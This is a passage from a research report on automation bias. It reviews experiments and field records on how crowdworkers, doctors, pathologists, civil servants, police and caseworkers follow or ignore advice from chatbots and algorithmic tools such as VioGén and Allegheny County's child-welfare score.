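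When participants opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42% of all such questions. Across the three experiments combined, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the rest of the time.

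Many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. Assuming it had no effect when people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where they opened it. That effect is serious, but about a third the size of the 79.8% figure.

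The chatbot also helped more than it harmed. It was wrong on about half the questions, but people with access to it still got about 51% right on average, five points more than people working alone. On these figures, if people had used it in the same way, access would have lowered the average only if the chatbot had been wrong on more than about 64% of the questions. Under the effort rule, someone who is right 46% of the time should accept answers that are right half the time, even if thinking takes no effort. However, the participants did not know the chatbot's accuracy, and those who were good at the puzzles stood to lose more accuracy by following it.

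Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had faced more wrong answers. A caseworker who feels surer of a wrong decision has less reason to review it.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right.

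| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With the bonus and feedback, people who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also did better on the questions they answered without the chatbot, so a wrong answer from it lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 points without the bonus and feedback.

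Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of them worked. The effort rule predicts that money should help. Feedback could instead help by showing people that the chatbot makes mistakes, which would correct any excessive trust in it.

Their second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants opened the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without a limit, and once they had opened it they followed about the same share of wrong answers. If people used the chatbot mainly to save effort, they might have been expected to use it more when rushed. But the result is only weak evidence against that explanation, since typing a question and reading the reply also takes time. People with the time limit were also worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one, and did so for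 only 6.2% of the wrong answers they saw.

Shaw and Nave think that saving effort is not the main reason people follow wrong answers. They describe "cognitive surrender", in which people treat the chatbot's fluent and confident answer as authoritative and stop evaluating it. This resembles the deference explanation, and the results on trust seem to support it. Among people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following it, rather than correcting it, by about 4.4. But participants reported their trust after the task, and some may have given higher ratings because they had just relied on the chatbot. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about attitudes a week before the task.

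Other results suggest that people were avoiding effort. When people's enjoyment of demanding thought increased by the same amount, those odds fell by about half. None of the three experiments changed how hard the chatbot's answer was to check, so they cannot show whether people were deferring to it or avoiding the work of checking.

### Misjudging the effort saved

The effort rule assumes that people know how much effort a tool will save them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* with 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but people who used the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted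 and were no faster overall than people working alone.

They did find the work easier, however, rating its effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may confuse saving effort with saving time. So someone who uses a chatbot to avoid thinking may get what she wants even if she finishes no sooner.

In three studies with 2,691 people, the same team found that people also overestimate how much effort a chatbot saves (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026). Participants expected the chatbot to reduce effort by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They judged the effort of using the chatbot correctly but expected working alone to be harder than it was. On the easier tasks, people with the chatbot took about 10 seconds longer than those without it, partly because they had to write a prompt.

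A mistake like this would make the caseworker too willing to accept a flag. In the earlier example, deciding a claim herself took 1 unit of effort, and she accepted any tool that was right at least 80% of the time. If she overestimated that effort by the same proportion as these participants, she would think it took about 1.45 units, and her threshold would fall to about 75.5%. She would then accept advice from tools that were right between 75.5% and 80% of the time, even though rejecting it would be better for her own interests.

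Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the three studies, people did two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, then chose whether to use it on later tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were less likely to think that working alone would have been faster. Likewise, a caseworker who always accepts the flag may never learn how little work some files take.

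Neither paper measured over-reliance, because the researchers did not plant wrong answers. The participants were also predicting how long unfamiliar tasks would take. An experienced caseworker who has read hundreds of files may know quite well how much effort the next one will need, though she may lose that knowledge if she stops reading them.

### When people ignore good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to Beck and colleagues' description of this work, people do this even when the algorithm performs better overall than people do. A caseworker who remembers two false flags from last week may ignore the next twenty, even if most of them are right.

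People do not always react this way. Shaw and Nave cite 2019 research by Logg, Minson and Moore, which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In the emissions experiment, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no detectable difference to how people treated the next seven. But participants there had to work out for themselves which suggestions were wrong, so algorithm aversion may depend on people noticing an error.

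*Leaving money on the table* more directly challenges the idea that people rely too heavily on good tools. In this 2025 paper's experiment, 127 people did a signal detection task, deciding whether a signal was present when the evidence was unclear. Some had a more reliable aid than others, and some had a harder task. With the aid, they always did worse than someone making the best use of it would have. The gap was widest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have relied on it most.

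The desire to save effort does not easily explain this result, since a hard task and a reliable aid both give people more reason to accept the advice. The result is still consistent with the finding that people over-rely on wrong advice, because the same person can reject one correct output in ten and accept most wrong ones. The experiment suggests that people do not adjust enough to a tool's quality, so they may trust a bad tool too much and a good one too little.

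The type of task may also matter. In signal detection, people often form an impression as soon as they look at the evidence, so ignoring their own view saves them little effort. A caseworker who receives a fraud flag has no view until she opens the file, so she might over-rely on the flag. But she might give too little weight to a tool that estimates a claimant's honesty after an interview, because by then she already has an opinion.

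Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment also under-used the chatbot. When it had the right answer, they still got 29% of the questions wrong. Based on the reported rates, at most about 4 of those 29 percentage points came from people who saw the right answer and rejected it. In nearly all the other cases, participants had never opened the chat. They could not have known its answer was right, but many would have done better by asking.

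### From participants to professionals

None of these experiments studied professionals doing their own jobs. Training should matter, because a professional can do more of the work accurately and with less effort. An experienced accountant would probably catch many of the reporting mistakes that crowdworkers missed. But someone who has handled thousands of cases may have learned to skip steps that a newcomer would take. The experiments can show that people act differently when checking or overriding takes more or less effort, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital or a benefits office.

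The stakes were also small. A participant who could earn 20 cents by solving a puzzle had little reason to think hard about it, while a doctor who misses a tumour may be troubled by the mistake or lose her licence. Professionals may therefore accept bad advice less readily than these participants did. Nobody in the experiments suffered when a participant was wrong, so the results cannot show whether the wish to protect someone else would make people check more carefully. A claimant depends mainly on that wish when the caseworker has little to lose herself.

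Experiments also plant errors far more often than most useful tools make them. When half the outputs are wrong, a check that catches 80% of errors finds one error per 2.5 cases, compared with one per 25 for the caseworker's tool, which is wrong 5% of the time. Participants still accepted many wrong answers, even though they had much more to gain from each check than the caseworker does, which they didn't know. People may let even more errors through when errors are rare.

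Rare errors also do less damage in total. If the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had used, in the same way, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have got about 69% of the questions right, compared with 46% without it. That gain would mostly reflect how badly they did on their own, so a caseworker who is usually right without help has much less to gain.

The experiments were also short, and participants had little else to do. In the emissions study, participants saw a question on every screen about whether the AI system's figure was correct. The caseworker sees no such question and has other claims waiting. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may have been too few for fatigue to show. At ten minutes a file, the caseworker would get through ten claims in less than two hours.

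## Experiments with working professionals

In experiments with pilots and doctors, experience usually weakens over-reliance on automated tools without removing it. This only partly supports the idea that trained professionals should be harder to mislead than crowdworkers because their expertise helps them spot a tool's mistakes.

### Pilots and radiologists

In an early simulator study, an automated checklist led most pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested in a 1998 study whether accountability would reduce such errors. Professional pilots flew simulated flights with several opportunities for omission and commission errors. Holding some pilots more accountable for their performance than others made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found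 this link only afterwards, and these pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

When the pilots described their decisions, they also tended to recall cues they would have expected but that had never appeared. A caseworker explaining why she stopped a payment might likewise mention evidence that was not in the file.

*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who thought that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to look for other information. The pilot studies fit that explanation but do not test it, because the researchers did not vary how hard the other instruments were to check.

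*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

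| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all experience levels were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Even the very experienced group chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

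These figures do not show how many patients would have received the wrong care, because a radiologist who chooses a category next to the correct one may still recommend the same next step. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

The experiment also did not test how radiologists rated mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate, in which case the radiologists would have made some of the same mistakes alone.

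### The same readers with and without a tool

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

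On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Since the readers had mostly caught these cancers the first time, without the tool, the images evidently contained enough evidence to find them. This drop is close to this report's definition of over-reliance, and it is much stronger evidence than a low score alone on cases where the tool was wrong.

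With the tool, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they had read the same cases alone. Without the unaided round for comparison, the low 39% rate would have looked as if the false alarms had badly misled them.

One possible reason is that readers dismissed the marks as false alarms and took the absence of marks elsewhere as reassurance. Another is that by the second round they had become less willing to call women back for more tests, which would also make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Every reader worked without the tool first, so the design does not separate the tool's effect from a general change between rounds.

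Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the tool missed, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. Few experiments with professionals have measured checking this directly, and the drop is consistent with readers saving effort. But the rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which would be closer to deference than to skipping the check.

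Looking less at some parts of an image can also be useful. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and paid more attention to suspicious areas. The same shift could help when the tool marks the right area but do harm when it misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the NHS study took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A patient whose cancer the tool missed may therefore get a quicker reading.

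Other experiments have found that wrong advice misleads professionals. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than at baseline.

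### Good and bad advice from ChatGPT

The mammography tools marked an image or suggested a category, whereas a chatbot can also give arguments for a diagnosis. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, other diagnostic resources, or both.

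Half the physicians got ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They meant the errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify, according to the trial registration reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three physicians graded the reasoning behind the diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from.

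Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second.

The averages for the second group include three cases with sound advice. If its physicians did as well on those as the first group did, they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The planted errors would then have kept them from ranking the right diagnosis first in roughly 29 of every 100 such cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

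This trial compares good advice with flawed advice and has no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that flawed advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone. For example, a physician who would score 60% unaided, 85% with good advice and 73% with partly flawed advice would still do better with the tool than without it. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

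*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan that, unlike the first, had an unaided group. Physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The participants, cases or grading probably differed too much between the trials to compare this 42.6% with the 73.3% scored by physicians given flawed advice in the first trial, and so to tell whether that advice was better than none. Physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9% in the first trial but only 71.4% in Pakistan.

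Saving time does not seem to have been the main benefit. In the trial with an unaided group, physicians using the model averaged 604 seconds per case, and those without it averaged 635. After adjustment, the model group was only 6 seconds faster, with a confidence interval from 68 seconds faster to 55 seconds slower. The model may still have made the work feel easier, as Yu and colleagues found with their chatbot users, but the trial did not report perceived effort.

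### Time pressure and anchoring

Doctors often have less than 75 minutes for six cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

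Laboratories need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly estimates that a sample meets this threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

The experts made 560 estimates with the tool. In 67 of these, they moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the tool. They corrected a wrong first estimate in 29 cases and abandoned a right one in 38, so these changes introduced slightly more errors than they fixed. Yet on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage when they had the tool. This is possible because most estimates can move closer to the truth while a few cross the line in the wrong direction.

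Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. They divide by all 560 estimates, including those where the tool was right or the expert was already wrong, when this kind of error was impossible. Experts who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion must therefore have changed to a wrong estimate more than 7% of the time. But people who estimate the same percentage twice will sometimes go from right to wrong by chance. No group repeated the task without the tool, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the tool.

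The experts also showed an anchoring effect, meaning that seeing a number pulled their own estimates towards it. On average they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the tool's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the tool's figure of 40% would end up at about 30%, on the other side of the line. Moving halfway makes sense if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because the average is then better than either. But this tool was accurate on only about half of the images. The experts still moved towards its poorer estimates, though by less.

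| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the tool (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the tool (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right first estimates abandoned for the tool's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average share of the way moved towards the tool's estimate | 48% | 54% |

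Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a correct estimate, but it moved their estimates further towards the tool's by a small, statistically significant amount. Their errors after abandoning a correct estimate look more severe under time pressure, but with 19 such cases in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

These results give the effort explanation some support, because the experts relied more on the tool when it was harder to form their own view. But a strict time limit would likely have the same effect even on people willing to do the work, because they would have a less developed view to weigh against the tool's. Relying more on the tool when rushed may also have been sensible, since it helped on average.

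More experienced experts relied on the tool less. In the statistical model, experts with more than 15 years' experience moved their answers about 18 percentage points less of the way towards the tool's than those with under five. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the model provides little evidence about beginners.

### Seeing the advice first

Rosbach's pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the tool's, whereas a caseworker sees the fraud flag as soon as she opens the claim. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared both orders in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. Some physicians made a diagnosis, then saw the AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. Others answered with the suggestion visible from the start, then reconsidered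 after it disappeared.

Whether physicians saw the advice before or after deciding for themselves made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final diagnoses. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, because they found more "deferential" physicians among those who saw the advice first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when a language model explained the suggestion. Xu and colleagues report no significance test for the increase among physicians in the preprint's main text, and the smaller increase among members of the public was not statistically significant.

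The measure also has a problem. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if all of that person's correct answers came in cases where the AI tool was also correct. But a physician could miss every case the tool got wrong simply because those cases were hard. Without the tool, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions from the tool. If they had ignored it and done equally badly on those cases, about 74% would still have counted as deferential (0.885 to the power of 2.5).

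*Nature Medicine* published a version of this research in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, states that clinicians who saw the advice first became "noticeably more likely to defer". The preprint makes this plausible, but it does not establish that patients would get worse diagnoses as a result.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, since wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Their low starting accuracy of 11.5% weakens this conclusion, because it could not fall much further. A better comparison is with the 320 medical students who did the same task. They were more often deferential than the physicians, which is consistent with the differences by experience in the mammography and pathology experiments.

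### Professionals who ignore good advice

The skin experiment suggests that physicians can also rely on a tool too little. With the tool, their first-choice accuracy rose to about 33%, but the tool was right in about 79% of cases. Physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and even then they included the right one only about 60% of the time. Many evidently saw a correct diagnosis and left it out or ranked it below another. For patients with Lyme disease, these missed diagnoses could matter more than the few correct ones that physicians might have abandoned because of a wrong suggestion.

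In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their assessments, but seeing the AI predictions did not consistently improve them.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists under-relied on the AI system, giving its information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own view, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and a tool both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs of disease, so this mistake can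 make a radiologist too confident when the tool agrees with her. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the tool than to have them work together.

Physicians have also under-used language models. In the Pakistani trial with an unaided group, the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a wider gap among 50 physicians in the United States. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

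These results are consistent with the finding that wrong advice misleads professionals. In the ChatGPT trial and the mammography experiments, researchers measured what happens when a tool is wrong, while Agarwal and Goh measured how well people use it overall. The same radiologist can follow wrong advice and ignore correct advice, so telling her to be more sceptical of a very accurate tool could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

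### Civil servants and stereotypes

Few of these experiments were done outside medicine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three from the Netherlands, in which participants made hypothetical decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people are especially prone to defer to automation, they should follow the algorithm more than the expert.

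The researchers found no difference between how often participants followed the algorithm and how often they followed the human expert, whether among 605 participants in the first experiment, 904 in the second, or 1,345 civil servants in the third. This counts against the idea that officials defer to a tool because it is a machine. They may still over-rely on it as defined here, because someone who follows the algorithm and the expert equally may be too ready to follow both.

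The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched stereotypes about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A caseworker with this tendency might carefully check a fraud flag on someone she considers honest but accept one on a member of a group she distrusts. An office's average rate of over-reliance could look low even if the errors fell mostly on one group of claimants.

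The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the danger. But civil servants may never have had the tendency, and it is unclear which explanation is right because nobody ran the same experiment with them before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the second experiment, whose participants were not working officials.

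### Whether saving effort is the cause

Most of these experiments measured which advice professionals followed, not how carefully they checked it. Dratsch's radiologists may have not looked closely, trusted a system that had been right ten times in a row, or seen the contrary signs and doubted themselves. Any of these would produce the same wrong ratings. In the 2025 ChatGPT trial, researchers planted errors that the physicians should have been able to find. The trial is therefore good evidence of over-reliance, but its scores do not show why some physicians missed the errors. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a cue would prompt physicians to check the advice.

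Time per case is a poor measure of how much professionals check a tool's advice. A physician with a chatbot may spend two minutes less on her own reasoning and two minutes more on reading its answer, so her total time stays the same. The eye-tracking and the ten-second limit come closer to measuring checking, and both showed small shifts toward saving effort. But none of these experiments kept the advice the same while changing how hard it was to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes.

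Confidence also seems to affect reliance. Rosbach's pathologists rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 with the tool and 3.3 without it. The more confident they felt when using it, the further they moved towards its estimate, while those who had been more confident on their own moved slightly less. So some of their reliance may have come from feeling sure rather than from saving effort.

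## Records of tools in use: judges, police, caseworkers and clinicians

In the experiments, researchers usually chose which advice would be wrong, so they could tell who followed wrong advice. An office that uses a tool every day has far more cases, all of them real, but it may store only the tool's output and the final decision. These records show how often staff agreed with the tool, but not whether they were right to agree. Records are much more informative when something else, such as a software fault, reveals which outputs were wrong.

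### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profiles reflected a person's "employment potential". A person's profile limited the kinds of help they could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

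Clerks could change profiles, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they changed well under 1% of them, partly because they lacked time.

This may have been rubber-stamping, but nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. To find out, someone would have had to offer people the help their profile ruled out and see whether it got them jobs. Even a careful clerk would have missed some wrong profiles. HIIG reports that unemployed people tried to game the system, and a clerk can't easily tell whether an answer is entirely honest.

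The rules also made it hard to change a person's category. In the emissions experiment, people rejected fewer figures when they had to type a replacement. A Polish clerk who had read the file and disagreed with the profile might likewise have left the profile unchanged to avoid the extra work.

*Profiling help for an unemployed person* reports that job-centre staff criticised the system because each profile allowed only a limited range of help, which kept them from working effectively. This makes excessive trust a less likely reason for accepting the profiles, although staff could have disliked the help on offer and still thought the profiles accurate. Lack of time is a plausible explanation for their acceptance, but a national override rate cannot confirm it. Comparing busy job centres with quiet ones might, if staff in the quiet ones changed many more profiles.

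Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling in Poland excluded a large number of unemployed people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Someone given the wrong profile therefore had no formal way to get it corrected. The rules would also have excluded many people whose profiles were correct, so more careful clerks could have prevented only part of the harm. Poland abolished the profiling in June 2019.

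### Police risk scores in Spain

Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a form, and the system turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels and watch over her around the clock at the highest.

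*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that Spanish police officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases, and concludes that they are "delegating their agency onto the system". The 95% comes from earlier work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* dates the finding to 2014. The police have changed the form since then, including in 2019, so the figure describes an older version of the tool. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone, but the figure is a share of cases and doesn't show how many officers ever changed a score.

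Officers can raise a risk level but cannot lower it, according to Eticas. An officer who considers a level too high therefore has to leave it and is counted as agreeing. Suppose the system's level is right for 80% of women, too low for 5% and too high for 15%. Officers who noticed every mistake would raise the level for the 5% but could not lower it for the 15%, so they would be counted as agreeing in 95% of cases.

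Officers also influence the level before the system calculates it. The 2019 form has 35 risk indicators, such as threats or signs of extreme jealousy, and the officer decides whether each one is present. If she thinks a man is dangerous, she can give more weight to ambiguous signs, and then she has no need to override the result. The caseworker with the fraud flag has no such influence, because the system produces the flag without her input. The 95% may therefore understate how much officers' judgement affects the outcome.

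Raising a level creates more work for the police. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol for the current version of the system, sets deadlines for reassessing each active case:

| Risk level | Next routine reassessment due within |
|---|---|
| Low | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 days without |
| Medium | 30 days |
| High | 7 days |
| Extreme | 72 hours |

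An officer who raises a woman's risk level from low to high therefore commits the police unit to reviewing the case again within a week instead of two or three months. The effort rule counted only the effort of working out the case, not the work that follows the officer's decision. That extra work could tempt officers to leave a level unchanged even if they suspect it is too low, though nobody has shown that they do. Eticas cites a 2020 claim by Estévez Mendoza that officers relied more on the system when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures and says it has no data on how workload affects women's protection.

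It is also hard to tell which risk levels were wrong. If a woman at high risk suffers no further violence, the level may have been too high, or the protection may have worked. Killings are easier to count but easy to misread. Most women in the system have low levels. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the bottom two of the five levels then used. The proportion of women killed is greater at the higher levels, but because so many women have low levels, most of those killed after making a report had low levels too, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note in an academic poster. This does not by itself show that the tool misses the most dangerous men and that officers accept its mistakes.

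The system also warns of cases with a risk of homicide. According to the poster's figures, partners or former partners killed about 53 women a year in Spain between 2014 and 2023, and about 16 of them had made a report. If the poster is right that the warning identifies about 80% of such cases, it would apply to about 13 of the 16. In an average month of 2024, 10,956 cases had this warning, which is more than 800 for each of those 13 women killed in a whole year. An officer may handle these warnings for her entire career without seeing one followed by a killing, so experience won't teach her which ones she can safely discount.

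Whether an officer over-relied on a low risk level depends on what a reasonable check would have found at the time. The 2025 protocol lets officers raise the level if they think signs of danger not captured by the form's indicators make it necessary. To judge whether officers missed such signs, someone would need to read the police file for each case, including the many in which nothing happened afterwards. The 95% figure is not based on such a review.

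Departing from the score can also be dangerous. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm gave a woman a low risk level and the officers recorded an even lower one without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for the inadequate protection she received. The raise-only rule forbids lowering the level, so the officers may have been working under different rules, or they may have lowered it despite the rule.

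The successor system, VioGén-2, operates under the 2025 protocol, which took effect on 30 June 2025. It has four risk levels instead of five, having dropped the lowest, and officers can still raise the assigned level but not lower it. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports that the ministry plans a larger change in 2026, when it will revise the risk indicators and expects to add digital violence, attempted strangulation and attacks during pregnancy. A university team is recalibrating the tool and testing whether AI would improve it. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), the team's director says the ministry will not let an algorithm decide alone.

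The system held 111,166 active and supervised cases by September 2026, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026). El País's account of VioGén-2's first year gives no override rate, although police have made more than eight million assessments since 2007. The government had also refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm and had not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The 95% figure, now 12 years old, is therefore weak evidence of how officers use the current tool.

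### A fault in a child-welfare score

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers tell which outputs were wrong, which is not possible with the Polish and Spanish records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a family. They used the fault as a natural experiment, because it changed what the call workers saw much as an experimenter would.

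In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records, such as past involvement with child welfare or the criminal courts, to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. The worker sees the highest score for any child involved. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

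Because of the fault, the tool sometimes wrongly read parts of a family's record as zero. Some families got the wrong score, though the error was usually small. The researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. They analyzed 11,802 calls, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse.

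| Calls after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

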